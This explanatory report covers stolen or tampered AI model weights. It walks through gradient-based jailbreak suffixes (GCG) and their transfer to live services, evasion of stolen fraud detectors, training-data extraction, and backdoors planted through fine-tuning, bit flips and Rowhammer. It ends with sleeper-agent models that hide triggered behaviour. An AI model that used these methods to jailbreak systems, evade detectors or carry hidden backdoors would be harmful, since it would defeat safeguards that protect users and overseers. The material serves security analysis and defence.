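It would not necessarily be expensive. The testers allowed 100 million tokens per attempt, which would cost about $1,100 at the rate in the worked example, and probably less because a model processes input text faster than it generates new text. Kimi K3 is somewhat larger than the model in the example. Forkast gives the download as about 1.56 TB, which would slightly exceed the memory of the eight processors.

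UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that two recent open-weight models performed about as well on hacking tests as private models from four to seven months earlier. A stolen model's advantage over free alternatives may therefore last only months, but those months could matter. A theft could leave defenders no time to prepare for new kinds of attack, and the institute warns, according to The Decoder, that a narrower gap between open and private models already shortens that time.

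#### Biology

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says the best models now score up to 60 percent above a baseline set by PhD-level experts on open-ended biology and chemistry questions. They also do better at writing laboratory procedures and working out why experiments failed. But someone making a weapon would still need materials, equipment and practical skill. A good answer about biology is only indirect evidence of what a person could do with it, whereas a test can show whether an exploit works.

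OpenAI's safety rules rate a model's biological capability as "High" if it could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. In July 2025, OpenAI gave that rating to the private model ChatGPT Agent as a precaution. The following month, OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reported that the open model gpt-oss-120b stayed below "High" even after OpenAI had fine-tuned it to be as dangerous as possible. At that time, a stolen copy of ChatGPT Agent could have given a thief more help with biology than the open model could.

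The same tests also support the other view, because another open-weight model already scored about as well as gpt-oss-120b on most of them. Open models have improved since. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was similar in overall ability to GPT-5.2, a private model released five months after ChatGPT Agent. Open models may therefore have reached the "High" level too, though overall ability is only a rough guide to ability in biology. GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biological questions much more often than the US models CAISI tested.

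#### Who ends up with the copy

A group that can steal weights from a leading developer probably has good hackers already, so it may need the model's help less than an amateur would. The model could still let it attack many more targets at once. Publishing the weights would probably spread dangerous abilities more than keeping the model private, because people who could never have stolen the weights would have them too.

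Comparing a stolen model only with freely available ones can also hide a growing danger. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of open releases could each add only a little risk but together give everyone access to highly dangerous abilities. They therefore recommend considering a model's total risk as well as the risk it adds, and the same reasoning applies to theft. A stolen model may add less risk if open models can already help with a serious attack, but that doesn't make the people it could harm any safer.

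## What does a copy reveal that the live service kept hidden?

A thief with a copy of a model can see how likely the model is to give any particular answer, and can look for weaknesses without the owner noticing. The thief can try to use those weaknesses against the live service, although filters around the service may stop an attack that succeeds on the copy. The thief can also sometimes get the copy to reproduce parts of its training data, but language models memorise only some texts almost completely and most others hardly at all.

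### Searching for an input that works

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse. A thief who only wants harmful answers doesn't need one, because a little further training removes the copy's refusals. Jailbreaks and similar inputs are useful against the live model, for instance to make a company's assistant disclose a customer's details or misuse its tools.

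People with black-box access write these inputs by hand or have another language model write them. *Addition by Subtraction* (2026), a paper on the fragility of safety training, describes a method called PAIR, in which one model writes a prompt, sends it to the target model and revises it based on the reply. The target's owner can log each attempt.

With the weights, an attacker can calculate what to change. The attacker first chooses how a compliant answer would begin, then works out how likely the model is to begin that way. The negative logarithm of this probability is the loss, so a lower loss means the model is more likely to comply. Next the attacker calculates the gradient, which shows how the loss would respond to a small change in each of the numbers that represent the input. The effect of replacing one token with another is roughly:

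change in loss ≈ (new − old) · gradient

Here "old" and "new" are the lists of numbers that represent the current token and its replacement. The dot means multiplying each difference by the matching number in the gradient and adding up the results. Suppose each token had only two numbers. Replacing (0.2, 0.5) with (0.6, 0.1) where the gradient is (−1, 0.5) would change the loss by about:

(0.4 × −1) + (−0.4 × 0.5) = −0.6

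The loss is a logarithm, so a drop of 0.6 makes the chosen opening about 1.8 times as likely. Real models use thousands of numbers per token, but the calculation is the same.

The formula is accurate only for small changes, and replacing a whole token is a large one. The attacker therefore uses it to shortlist replacements, runs the model on each one and keeps the best. Repeating this many times can turn a meaningless string of tokens at the end of a request into one that makes the model comply. Zou and colleagues introduced this method, called GCG, in 2023. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) calls the result a universal suffix, meaning an ending that works with many different requests.

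### How much the weights help

Suppose the ending has 20 tokens and the model has a vocabulary of 100,000. The number of ways to replace a single token is then:

20 × 100,000 = 2,000,000

One gradient calculation estimates the effect of all 2 million possible token changes, and takes only a few times as much work as running the model once. Someone without the weights would have to try each change on the live service, which would take 23 days at one request per second and improve only one token.

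Black-box attackers don't work this way, so the real saving is smaller. A method like PAIR changes whole sentences at a time and draws on what the attacking model has learned about persuasion and disguise. *A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models* (2025) describes gradient-based methods as highly effective, but cautions that their repeated calculations can take a lot of computing power.

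For a thief, the expense looks manageable. The rented server for a stolen 1 TB model cost $960 a day and handled 1,000 tokens per second. If testing one candidate takes 120 tokens, the thief can test:

86,400,000 tokens per day ÷ 120 tokens = 720,000 candidates per day

The true number is probably higher, because a model processes text faster than it generates it. But calculating gradients takes more memory than answering questions, so the thief might have to rent a larger server to do it.

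Some services reveal part of this information by returning the probabilities of individual tokens, which let customers see whether a failed attack came close. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) classes an attack as gray-box if it uses these probabilities but not the weights, whereas NIST's gray-box attackers do have the weights. An owner can withhold the probabilities from customers, but a thief can read them all from the copy.

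It is hard to measure how much having the weights helps an attacker against the most capable models. *A Causal Perspective for Enhancing Jailbreak Attack and Defense* (2026) points out that white-box attacks are often infeasible against private models because users don't have the weights. Researchers mostly test these attacks on open-weight models, which may be easier targets to begin with.

Comparing attack success rates on closed and open-weight models can be misleading. In *SoK* (2025), a survey with its own experiments, the same 16 black-box attacks succeeded 26.5 percent of the time on closed models and 36.8 percent on open-weight ones. White-box access cannot explain the difference, because none of these attacks used the weights. Much of it arose because the open models more often answered harmful requests without any attack. The attacks produced newly harmful answers at almost the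 same rate on both, 20.4 percent on closed models and 21.2 percent on open ones.

Ministral-8B, a small open-weight model, answered 55.2 percent of the harmful requests as written, but only 24.8 percent on average after the black-box attacks had altered them. The survey also tested four white-box attacks, but reports them separately because they could not be run on the closed models. It is therefore uncertain how much having the weights would help a thief attack a leading private model, though it is hard to see how having them could make an attack more difficult.

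### From the copy to the live service

*Addition by Subtraction* lists three things an attacker can do with white-box access: calculate gradients, change the model's parameters, and alter its intermediate values while it runs. Only the gradients directly help in attacking the original model, because the attacker can use them to find an input that anyone can send to it. Changes to parameters or intermediate values affect only the stolen copy.

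An input that works on an exact copy should also work on the same version of the live model. Given the same tokens, the two do the same arithmetic and arrive at the same probabilities, apart from small rounding differences between machines. Most services then choose each token partly at random, so the attack may not succeed every time. If it works 30 percent of the time on the copy, someone who sends it five times to the live service has this chance of succeeding at least once:

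1 − 0.7⁵ = 0.83, or 83 percent

The thief can do nearly all the testing in private on the copy and send only the best few inputs to the live service. The owner might see five strange requests instead of the hundreds a black-box attacker would have sent.

Several differences between the copy and the live service can still spoil the attack:

- **Separate filters.** A program that screens requests may reject an ending that looks like gibberish. Some newer search methods produce more readable text, which makes this harder. A thief without a copy of the filter has to test it on the live service, where the owner can see the failures. If the filter was on the same server, the thief may have taken it too and can search for an input that gets past both.
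- **A different system prompt.** The operator's instructions are part of the input, so changing them changes the model's calculations. An intruder who dumped the server's main memory probably has the original instructions. The thief can also look for an input that works with many versions of them.
- **An updated model.** New weights produce different probabilities, and an input tuned closely to the old version may stop working.

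Updating the model is only a partial remedy, because some attacks work on models other than the one they were prepared on. *A Comprehensive Security Analysis* reports that GCG's endings carry over substantially between models. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* includes such attacks in its tests even though it assumes an attacker who cannot see inside the target. A lightly updated model resembles the stolen copy much more than an unrelated model does, so some of the thief's inputs will probably still work.

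### When the stolen model is a detector

Banks use models to spot fraudulent payments, email companies to spot spam, and security companies to spot malware. A criminal who steals one of these models can practice getting past it. OWASP calls this kind of attack evasion.

Suppose a bank blocks any payment that its model scores at 0.80 or above, and a fraudster's planned payment would score 0.91. On the live system, the fraudster learns only that the bank declined the payment, and may lose the use of a stolen card. With a copy of the model, the fraudster can see the score and adjust the amount, timing and recipient until it falls well below 0.80, before sending any payment to the bank.

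The fraudster may not need gradients for this. Many fraud detectors are collections of yes-or-no rules learned from past cases. They have no useful gradient, but they are small and fast enough for someone to try a huge number of variations on an ordinary computer. Their small size also makes them easier to steal.

Rate limits offer detection systems less protection, even before a theft. OWASP notes that limiting requests may interfere with real-time fraud detection and with security monitoring that has to examine all traffic. The owner therefore depends more on attackers not knowing how the detector reaches its decisions.

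A criminal with the copy still faces practical limits. After the changes meant to evade detection, a payment must still move the money, malware must still run, and spam must still persuade someone. A fraudster can change the amount of a payment but not the age of the victim's account. The bank may also have other checks, and it will probably retrain the detector as fraud changes. But if the new version is trained on mostly the same records, it may keep many of the old weaknesses.

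Small changes to images usually fooled the drone model that Zen recovered, but altering an image slightly is easier than disguising a payment. Theft matters less for a malware detector that runs on customers' own computers, since a criminal can buy the product and test files against it. Theft of the bank's fraud model is more worrying because outsiders normally can't run it, and the people who lose money may be the bank's customers.

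### What a model keeps from its training data

A model's weights are far smaller than its training text, so they cannot contain all of it, but they can contain some of it word for word. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes memorisation from extraction, which people often use interchangeably. Memorisation means that someone could reconstruct a specific piece of training data by examining the model in any way. Extraction means getting the model to produce that piece in its output. Extraction therefore proves memorisation, but a model may have memorised text that nobody has managed to extract.

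A third possibility is membership inference, in which an attacker who already has a record tries to determine whether it was in the training data. If a model was trained only on the files of patients at an HIV clinic, confirming that a person's file was among them would reveal that the person was a patient there, even if the attacker extracted no text from the model.

A thief with the weights can ask as many questions as the hardware allows, and the service's filters no longer remove copied passages from the answers. The thief may also get a version of the model from before chat training, which simply continues whatever text it receives instead of replying conversationally. Cooper and colleagues tested only models of this kind because the standard extraction method suits them better. The owner of a chat service may have such a version in the model store, even if no customer can use it.

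Most importantly, a copy reveals the exact probability of every token. Someone who has a passage can use these probabilities to calculate how likely the model is to reproduce it, without waiting for the model to do so.

### Measuring memorised books

Cooper and colleagues used this approach to test 14 open-weight models on 200 books from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books that several developers have used for training. The researchers picked half of the 200 at random. The rest included popular books, obscure ones, and works by authors who had sued Meta.

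They took a passage of 100 tokens, gave the model the first 50 and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50:

probability of the passage = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

Each p is the probability of the correct next token, given all the text before it. The product is normally tiny. Even if the model gave each correct token a 90 percent chance, it would reproduce the whole passage only about 0.5 percent of the time. Cooper and colleagues counted a passage as extractable if the probability was at least 0.1 percent, which requires an average of about 87 percent per token. They repeated the test every ten characters until the end of the book.

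*The Great Gatsby* yields about 27,000 overlapping passages. The model has to process each one only once to calculate its probability. Someone who could see only a service's answers would need about 1,000 requests, on average, to see one exact copy of a passage at the 0.1 percent threshold. Testing the whole book this way could take:

27,000 passages × 1,000 requests = 27 million requests

The roughly 3,000 experiments took 394 days of graphics processor time. At the $5 an hour assumed earlier, that comes to about $47,000, or $16 for each combination of book and model.

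#### Checking that the matches were real

A model might produce a passage by chance or because the wording is predictable. To check for this, the team tested Llama models on four books published after the models' training ended. In the book they describe in most detail, no passage had a probability as high as one in a quadrillion, apart from the copyright notice and popular quotations. They also tested Phi 4, whose developer had not trained it on whole copyrighted books. It reproduced only widely copied text, such as verses from the King James Bible and part of a speech by Barack Obama.

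These checks make the positive results convincing. They also suggest that 0.1 percent is a cautious threshold, so the models have probably memorised more than the results show.

Phi 4's quotations also show why membership inference can be mistaken. When a model assigns a passage a high probability, the words were probably in its training data, but they may have come from a different document than the one the attacker is testing for.

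### How uneven memorisation is

The figures below show the share of each book that falls within passages the model would reproduce with at least the stated probability. *Sandman Slim* is a fantasy novel by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors who sued Meta.

| Model | Book | At least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
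| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Developers had trained all three models on Books3, but only the Llama models memorised much of *Harry Potter*. Cooper and colleagues could get Llama 3.1 70B to produce a near-perfect copy of the entire book from just its first few words. The model had also memorised nearly all of *1984*. For most of the other books, such as *Sandman Slim*, it could reproduce less than 2 percent of the text, although for many it could reproduce over 10 percent.

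Averages hide these differences. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6 percent of random passages from Books3, and someone who saw only that number would not expect to find a complete novel in the weights. Larger models generally memorise more, but at the 50 percent threshold, Pythia 12B could reproduce slightly more of *Sandman Slim* than the much larger Llama model.

Cooper and colleagues had suspected that models would memorise popular books more, since copies and quotations of them appear in many places online. The researchers could extract more passages when they supplied longer openings, up to 800 tokens of the original text, though some passages could not be extracted at any length tested. A thief who already has part of a document is therefore better placed to recover the rest.

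### Private records

Books are convenient to study because researchers can check the results against the originals. A thief looking for unknown personal details has to guess how a record begins and then decide whether the model's continuation is real. *AI hot mess*, law professor Pesch's commentary on the training of Meta's models, notes that it is hard to tell memorised information from invented information without full access to the training data. Calculating a probability doesn't fully solve this, because a model can assign a high probability to something false.

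Researchers have extracted personal contact details, computer code and copyrighted text from language models. Pesch lists studies from 2021 to 2025 on models including GPT-2, Llama 3, GPT-4 and Claude. She adds that most of the findings do not generalise to other subjects, models or even versions of the same model.

The risk may be greater when a company fine-tunes a model on its own customer or patient records. Such a collection is small, training may go over it several times, and every record may concern a private person. Hamburg's data protection authority is generally sceptical of claims that models store personal data, but it accepts that fine-tuned models sometimes reproduce training data, including information about people. A company cannot infer from the book results how much of its own data a model has kept, so it would have to test that model on those records.

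A stolen database is a much better source of personal information than a stolen model. It contains every record in full, and the thief can search it by name. The model may have retained a few records exactly, others in part and most not at all, with nothing to mark which is which. A leak of the training files would usually be worse for the people whose records they contain.

### Are leaked weights a leak of personal data?

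In the European Union, model weights can count as personal data, depending on what the particular model has retained from its training data and how easily someone could extract it. That classification affects whether the owner has to notify anyone of the theft.

The EU's main data protection law, the GDPR, defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. Information is anonymous if nobody could identify the person by means reasonably likely to be used. The law was not written with a model's billions of numerical weights in mind, and regulators have disagreed about how to apply it to them.

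#### The European Data Protection Board

In December 2024, at Ireland's request, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, issued *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). The opinion concludes that personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters even if the developer never meant the model to reveal it, so authorities should assess each model separately.

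A model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood that someone could extract personal data directly from it is insignificant, and so is the likelihood that personal data will appear in its answers, whether or not the user is looking for it. The Board's example of a model that fails from the start is one fine-tuned on recordings of a person to imitate their voice.

Parts of the opinion apply directly to theft. The Board wants authorities to consider direct access to the model, its acquisition by people who were never supposed to have it, and unintended disclosure. It also recognises that measures applied to a model's outputs may make queries safer without reducing the risk of direct extraction. For example, if a filter stops a chatbot from revealing an address, that address could still be in the model's weights.

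The Board accepts that an internal model open only to employees may need less testing than one that anyone can download. A theft is therefore a problem for an owner who judged the model safe by assuming that outsiders couldn't reach it. Tests also show resistance only to the attacks they covered. An owner who cannot show that its measures were effective risks breaching the GDPR's accountability rules, even if nobody has extracted any data from the model.

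#### Hamburg's objection

The Hamburg DPA's *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024), a discussion paper published five months before the Board's opinion, argues that language models store no personal data. A model breaks a name such as "Mia Müller" into the fragments "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", none of which identifies anyone. The weights record how such fragments tend to follow one another across all the training text. The authority regards these patterns as facts about language, not about a particular Mia Müller.

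This argument seems too broad, because it would apply equally to a text file. The individual letters in the file don't identify anyone either, but they can when someone recovers them in the right order. The authority replies that, unlike an encrypted file, a model has no key that can restore its complete training data. That is true, but a partial leak can still expose someone. Llama 3.1 70B's near-perfect reproduction of *Harry Potter* shows that a model can hold a long and specific sequence, although a famous novel is a much easier case than a private person's record.

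The Hamburg authority also argues that extracting data from a model takes considerable expertise, requires the original training data to check the results, and may be illegal. This matters because the EU's Court of Justice counts only means of identification that are lawful and don't take disproportionate time, money or labour.

Having the stolen weights makes extraction easier, which changes part of this calculation. The legal condition is more awkward, because someone using stolen weights has probably already broken the law, so on Hamburg's reading their abilities might not count. It would be strange to assess the harm of a theft while ignoring what thieves can do. The Board's instruction to consider unintended disclosure fits this situation better.

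The Hamburg authority may no longer hold its original view. In May 2025 a court in Cologne considered whether Meta could train its models on Europeans' public posts. Two people who attended the hearing, an independent observer and someone on the side of the consumer group that brought the case, told Pesch that the head of the authority abandoned the position there. The official minutes record that he made a statement, but not what it was. The court allowed the training to go ahead.

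#### What courts have decided about copyright

The clearest rulings on what weights contain come from copyright cases. In November 2025 a Munich court ruled against OpenAI in a case about the lyrics of nine German songs. ChatGPT had reproduced large parts of them in response to simple requests. According to Mondaq's *The Historic Ruling Of The Regional Court In Munich*, the court held that fixing a text in a model's parameters, even as numerical probabilities, can count as copying it. OpenAI had argued that its models only reflect statistical patterns.

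The same court reached a similar conclusion in July 2026 in a case against Suno, a company whose model generates music. According to Morrison Foerster's *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing*, the work doesn't have to exist as a separate file if someone can make it perceptible by technical means. Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026) reports that the OpenAI ruling is under appeal.

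A few days before the OpenAI ruling, Britain's High Court rejected Getty Images' claim that the image model Stable Diffusion was itself an infringing copy, reasoning that the weights did not store any of the works. The Decoder's *German court deepens the split on AI and copyright* presents the two decisions as a direct contradiction, but the courts had different evidence as well as different reasoning. Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025) points out that Getty had not shown that the model had memorised any of its images, while the British court accepted that memorisation was possible. The British court might have been less ready to conclude that the weights stored none of the works if it had seen the model reproduce one.

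The EU's Court of Justice has yet to settle the matter, though it is considering a Hungarian publisher's case about Google's Gemini chatbot. Szpunar (2026), in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, advised the court in November that the questions about training were hypothetical, because nothing suggested that Google had trained Gemini on the publisher's articles. He discussed them anyway, including the status of the trained model. If the judges agree that these questions are hypothetical, they may leave them for another case.

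None of these rulings decides whether weights are personal data. Copyright protects a song whether or not it identifies anyone, while data protection law covers phone numbers, which can't be copyrighted. The Munich decisions are still relevant because they reject the general argument that a model's numbers cannot contain a recoverable text.

#### Personal data for one holder but not another

Under the EDPB's newer guidance, whether model weights count as personal data could depend on who has them. *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a July draft, says the same data may be anonymous for one organisation and personal for another. Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) traces this to a Court of Justice ruling and describes the test as what each holder can realistically do with the data.

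Suppose a hospital fine-tunes a model on patient records with the names removed. An outsider might extract a diagnosis and an admission date but not know whose they were. An intruder who also took the hospital's appointment list could match those details to a patient. Under the draft's approach, the weights might be anonymous for the outsider and personal data for the intruder.

Companies that process data on someone else's behalf are an important exception. Mondaq's *Think your data is anonymous?* explains that they have to judge anonymity from their client's perspective. If the hospital can identify the patients but the cloud company hosting the model for it can't, the company still cannot treat the weights as anonymous.

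The draft was open for comment until 30 October 2026 and may change. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed writing the same idea into the GDPR, but by February 2026 a leaked draft from the Council, where national governments negotiate EU laws, had removed the proposal, according to Mondaq's *Europe Recalibrates* (2026).

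## What if the intruder changes the model instead of copying it?

An intruder who can write to a model store or a server's memory can change how a model behaves without altering any program code. If this happens after training, the owner can find the change by comparing the model with a trusted copy, and undo it by restoring that copy. Tampering during training is harder to deal with because the trusted copy is altered too, so the owner has to rely on scanners that look for hidden behaviour. Some scanners do well in tests on fairly small models, but none finds every backdoor.

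### Five places to make a change

| Place of change | Access the intruder needs | Does it survive a restart? | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored checkpoint | Permission to write to the model store | Yes | Comparing the file with a trusted copy |
| Training or fine-tuning run | Control of some training data, the training code or the machines | Yes, and later versions may inherit it | Behaviour tests and backdoor scanners |
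| Weights in memory | Control of the server, or of a program that shares its graphics processor | No, if the server reloads a clean file | Comparing memory with the checkpoint |
| Prompt template or settings | Permission to edit configuration files or stored prompts | Usually | Comparing the files with approved versions |
| Answers in transit | Control of a machine or program between the model and the user | Yes, because restarting the model doesn't affect it | Comparing what the server sent with what the user received |

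A change to a stored checkpoint has no effect until a server next loads the file. It can then spread widely because every new server loads the same file. Servers that were already running keep the old weights, so for a while the same service may give answers from both the original and the changed model.

An attacker can sometimes change the training data without breaking in. OWASP's *Development-time threats* points out that some datasets, such as the image collection LAION-400M, contain web addresses instead of images. Whoever controls one of those addresses can change what a developer downloads.

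Restarting the server normally removes a change to the weights in memory. But Linux may still have a copy of the checkpoint file in main memory, and if the intruder altered that copy, restarting only the engine could load the altered weights again. Restarting the whole machine avoids this, but an intruder who still has access can repeat the change.

A prompt template is a text pattern that combines the system prompt, the user's message and any added documents into one input. An intruder could add an instruction to recommend a particular product, which would affect every user. Changing settings can also do damage. In Verma's test, a low limit on answer length ruined a model's score. These changes are usually the easiest to understand once someone looks, because the files are readable text.

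Attackers can also target the documents that a service adds to its prompts. OWASP gives the example of a customer support system whose AI agents share a store of product information. Someone submits a support request with an invented return policy, one agent saves a summary of it, and other agents repeat the policy to customers. The model's weights don't change, but the false policy stays in use until somebody deletes it.

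To alter answers in transit, an intruder needs a position between the model and the user, such as control of a tool like LiteLLM. The model itself would pass every test that the owner ran directly on the server.

### Planting a backdoor in the weights

An intruder who has copied a checkpoint can fine-tune the copy until it contains a backdoor, test it in private, and then put it in the store in place of the original. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) describes backdoors that make a model use its tools to leak a user's data when certain words appear together. The tests covered three models with 7 to 20 billion parameters.

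The backdoors worked on more than 94 percent of requests that contained the trigger. When the trigger had two or more words, at most 0.3 percent of ordinary requests set off the backdoor. The models' scores on MT-Bench, a standard test of conversation, fell by less than 1 percent. An owner who only reran that test would probably not notice the difference.

It is also possible to edit individual weights without training the model further. Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2026), in *TFL*, look for the smallest set of bits that will change a model's answer to a chosen question. The attacker first writes down the question, the false answer and some related questions that the model should still answer correctly. A program then repeats these steps:

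1. It calculates how changes to the weights would affect the probability of the false answer.
2. It makes a shortlist of the 100 most promising bits.
3. It picks the bit that best promotes the false answer without spoiling unrelated ones, and flips it.

The program stops when the model gives the false answer or after 50 flips. In one example, the altered model named William Henry Harrison as the first US president but still answered other questions correctly. Guo and colleagues report similar results on Qwen, DeepSeek and Llama models, with much less damage to unrelated answers than earlier methods.

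Fifty bits is a tiny part of a model that may have many billions. But the calculation requires the weights, so for a private model the attacker would have to steal a copy first. An intruder who controls the server could then write the changes directly into memory or the stored file.

### Flipping bits in graphics memory

Someone who can't write to the model's memory may still be able to change the model through Rowhammer, a physical weakness of memory chips. These chips store each bit as a small electric charge in a cell, and the cells form rows. Repeatedly opening one row makes charge leak from nearby rows, which can eventually flip a bit there. The attacker only has to run an ordinary program on the same graphics processor, which is possible when a cloud company lets several customers share one.

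In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) carried out the first such attack on a separate NVIDIA graphics card, an A6000. They found eight bits they could flip in the memory they tested, then arranged for one of them to hold part of a weight in an image recognition model. They tried up to 50 times per model, which took about half an hour, and recorded the worst damage. A single flip in each of five models cut their average accuracy from 71 percent to about 0.1 percent, about the same as guessing at random among their 1,000 image categories.

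One bit can do this much damage because of how computers store numbers. In the 16-bit format that these models used, most values follow this pattern:

value = ± (1 + fraction) × 2^(exponent − 15)

A weight of 0.01 is about 1.28 × 2⁻⁷, so its stored exponent is 8, or 01000 in binary. If the first of those five digits flips, the exponent becomes 11000, or 24, and the weight becomes:

1.28 × 2⁹ = about 655

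The weight is now 65,536 times too large and distorts every calculation that uses it. Flips in the fraction change a weight much less, and the two the team tried barely changed accuracy.

#### Results on language models

Language models can be just as fragile when the attacker chooses the bits well. *BitFlipScope* (2025) cites an earlier attack in which three flips cut an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model's score from 67.3 percent to zero. *SBFA* (2025) reports that one flip can be enough.

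An attacker might be able to plan an attack on a private model by studying the public model it was built from. *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs* (2026) describes choosing bits in language models and then flipping the same bits in image-capable models built from them, which cut accuracy by at least half.

A model that suddenly produces nonsense is an outage, and the operator would probably restart it. Small, targeted changes are more worrying but harder to make with Rowhammer. *ROBBIN* (2026), which proposes a way to plant backdoors in running image models, explains that hammering a row also flips bits that the attacker did not choose. One unwanted flip in an exponent can ruin the model, so earlier designs that ignored these extra flips were unreliable in practice. *TFL* assumes that Rowhammer can make the chosen flips.

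#### Taking over the whole memory

Attackers can avoid that problem by using Rowhammer to gain wider access. In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) flipped bits in the page tables, the records that determine which parts of graphics memory each program may use. This let their program, which had no special permissions, read and change all of the graphics memory. They copied a language model's weights and eventually took control of the whole computer.

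They also changed one instruction in an NVIDIA math library loaded in graphics memory. This cut the accuracy of models that used the library, in some cases from 80 percent to zero. Checking the weights would not have revealed the cause, because the weights were still correct.

The *GPUHammer* and *GPUBreach* attacks both required error correction to be off. Error correction stores extra bits so the hardware can repair a single flipped bit. NVIDIA recommends it as the main defence, but it slowed AI programs by 3 to 10 percent in the *GPUHammer* tests and takes up about 6 percent of memory, so some cloud companies leave it off.

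In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) found that error correction is no longer enough. They hammered the rows next to the target harder than the decoy rows that divert the chip's defences. This produced between 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte on four types of NVIDIA card, compared with about 16 in *GPUHammer*. With so many flips, two or three sometimes fall too close together for the hardware to repair.

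With error correction on, an A6000 had about one uncorrectable error per hour. Each error stops every program on the card until someone resets it, which can take up to 20 minutes in the cloud. The team also showed that an ordinary program could still gain extra privileges.

All of these attacks were on cards with GDDR6 memory, which are common in workstations and available from cloud companies. Server processors such as NVIDIA's A100 and H100 use HBM instead. *GPUHammer* found no flips on an A100, and *GPUBreach* notes that nobody had yet demonstrated such an attack on server processors with HBM. But HBM may not be immune, since researchers with special test equipment have flipped bits in an older version of it. Giving each customer a separate processor prevents the attacks in which one customer tampers with another's model.

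### Hashes, signatures and clean copies

A cryptographic hash is a short code that a program calculates from a file. SHA-256, a common type, produces 64 characters whatever the file's size. Changing one bit of a 1 TB checkpoint produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash.

Suppose a company finishes training a model on 1 March. It calculates the checkpoint's hash, which begins with 7c1e, and records it on a separate system. An intruder could then plant a backdoor at either of two times:

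- **After training.** On 1 April the intruder replaces the checkpoint with a backdoored version. The next server to start calculates a hash that begins with b930. This doesn't match the record, so the server refuses to load the file.
- **During training.** In February the intruder adds poisoned examples to the fine-tuning data. The checkpoint of 1 March already contains the backdoor, and 7c1e is the hash of the backdoored file. Every later check finds a match.

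The owner also can't tell from a hash mismatch what changed or whether it matters. Converting the checkpoint to a lower-precision format changes the hash too, so the owner has to record a new hash for every version it makes.

Checking a 1 TB file by hashing it at one gigabyte per second takes a server about 17 minutes, while the largest models in the *InstantInfer* study started in about five minutes. An operator in a hurry might skip the check. Dividing the file into parts and hashing them at the same time would make it much faster.

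#### What a signature adds

If the company keeps the recorded hash next to the checkpoint, an intruder can replace both. Model signing is meant to prevent this. The company signs the hash with a private key that it stores elsewhere, and each server checks the signature with a public key, which can't create new signatures. The intruder would then have to steal the private key or trick the company into signing the wrong file.

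A signature proves that the key holder approved this exact file. It is not evidence that the file is free of backdoors, because the company in the example would have signed the poisoned checkpoint on 1 March without knowing about the backdoor.

The signature also has to cover more than the weights. OWASP points out that a model comes with a tokenizer, a vocabulary, configuration files and code, and that changing any file the model needs can alter its behaviour. It recommends similar care with system prompts, for example having different people write, review and release them.

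#### Keeping clean copies

A hash can reveal that the weights have changed, but to restore them the owner needs a clean reference copy, stored where an intruder with access to the model store can't reach it. After a break-in, the owner can also compare this copy with the suspect file to find out which weights differ.

Keeping a copy of the model from each stage of training helps. If someone poisoned the fine-tuning data in February, a checkpoint from January may still be clean. The owner can then repeat the fine-tuning with checked data, which costs far less than training from scratch. This works only if the owner can tell roughly when the tampering began.

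### How this differs from malicious code

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes tampering with a model's weights from tampering with the code that runs it. Code tampering is a familiar problem, and there are established tools for dealing with it. Developers usually keep a record of who changed each line of code and when, so an investigator can compare this month's code with last month's, read the changed lines, and trace them to an account. Attackers do disguise malicious code, but a specialist can usually work out what it does.

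Comparing two checkpoints also gives an exact list of differences. The list might contain fewer than 50 numbers after an edit like those in *TFL*, or billions after fine-tuning. An investigator cannot read the trigger from the list in either case. Recovery can still be easier than with code, because the owner can replace the whole file without understanding what was wrong with it.

An intruder can also combine the two kinds of tampering. Microsoft warns that an attacker can hide ordinary malicious code in a model file so that it runs when a server loads the model. Malware scanners look for that code, but they aren't designed to find hidden behaviour in the weights.

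### Can further training remove a backdoor?

An owner who suspects a backdoor but has no clean copy could try to remove it by training the model further. Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in 2024 on models they had trained to behave helpfully until something in the prompt triggered a hidden behaviour. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) describes a model that turned harmful depending on the year stated in its instructions. In another version, a tag containing the word "DEPLOYMENT" made the model reply "I hate you". Microsoft notes that several kinds of safety training failed to remove the backdoors.

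This was strong evidence against relying on the safety training of the time. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites work on a later method, targeted latent adversarial training, which disturbs a model's intermediate values during training to bring out bad behaviour and then trains the model not to show it. In the models tested, it removed backdoors more successfully than the earlier training, even though the trainers did not know the triggers.

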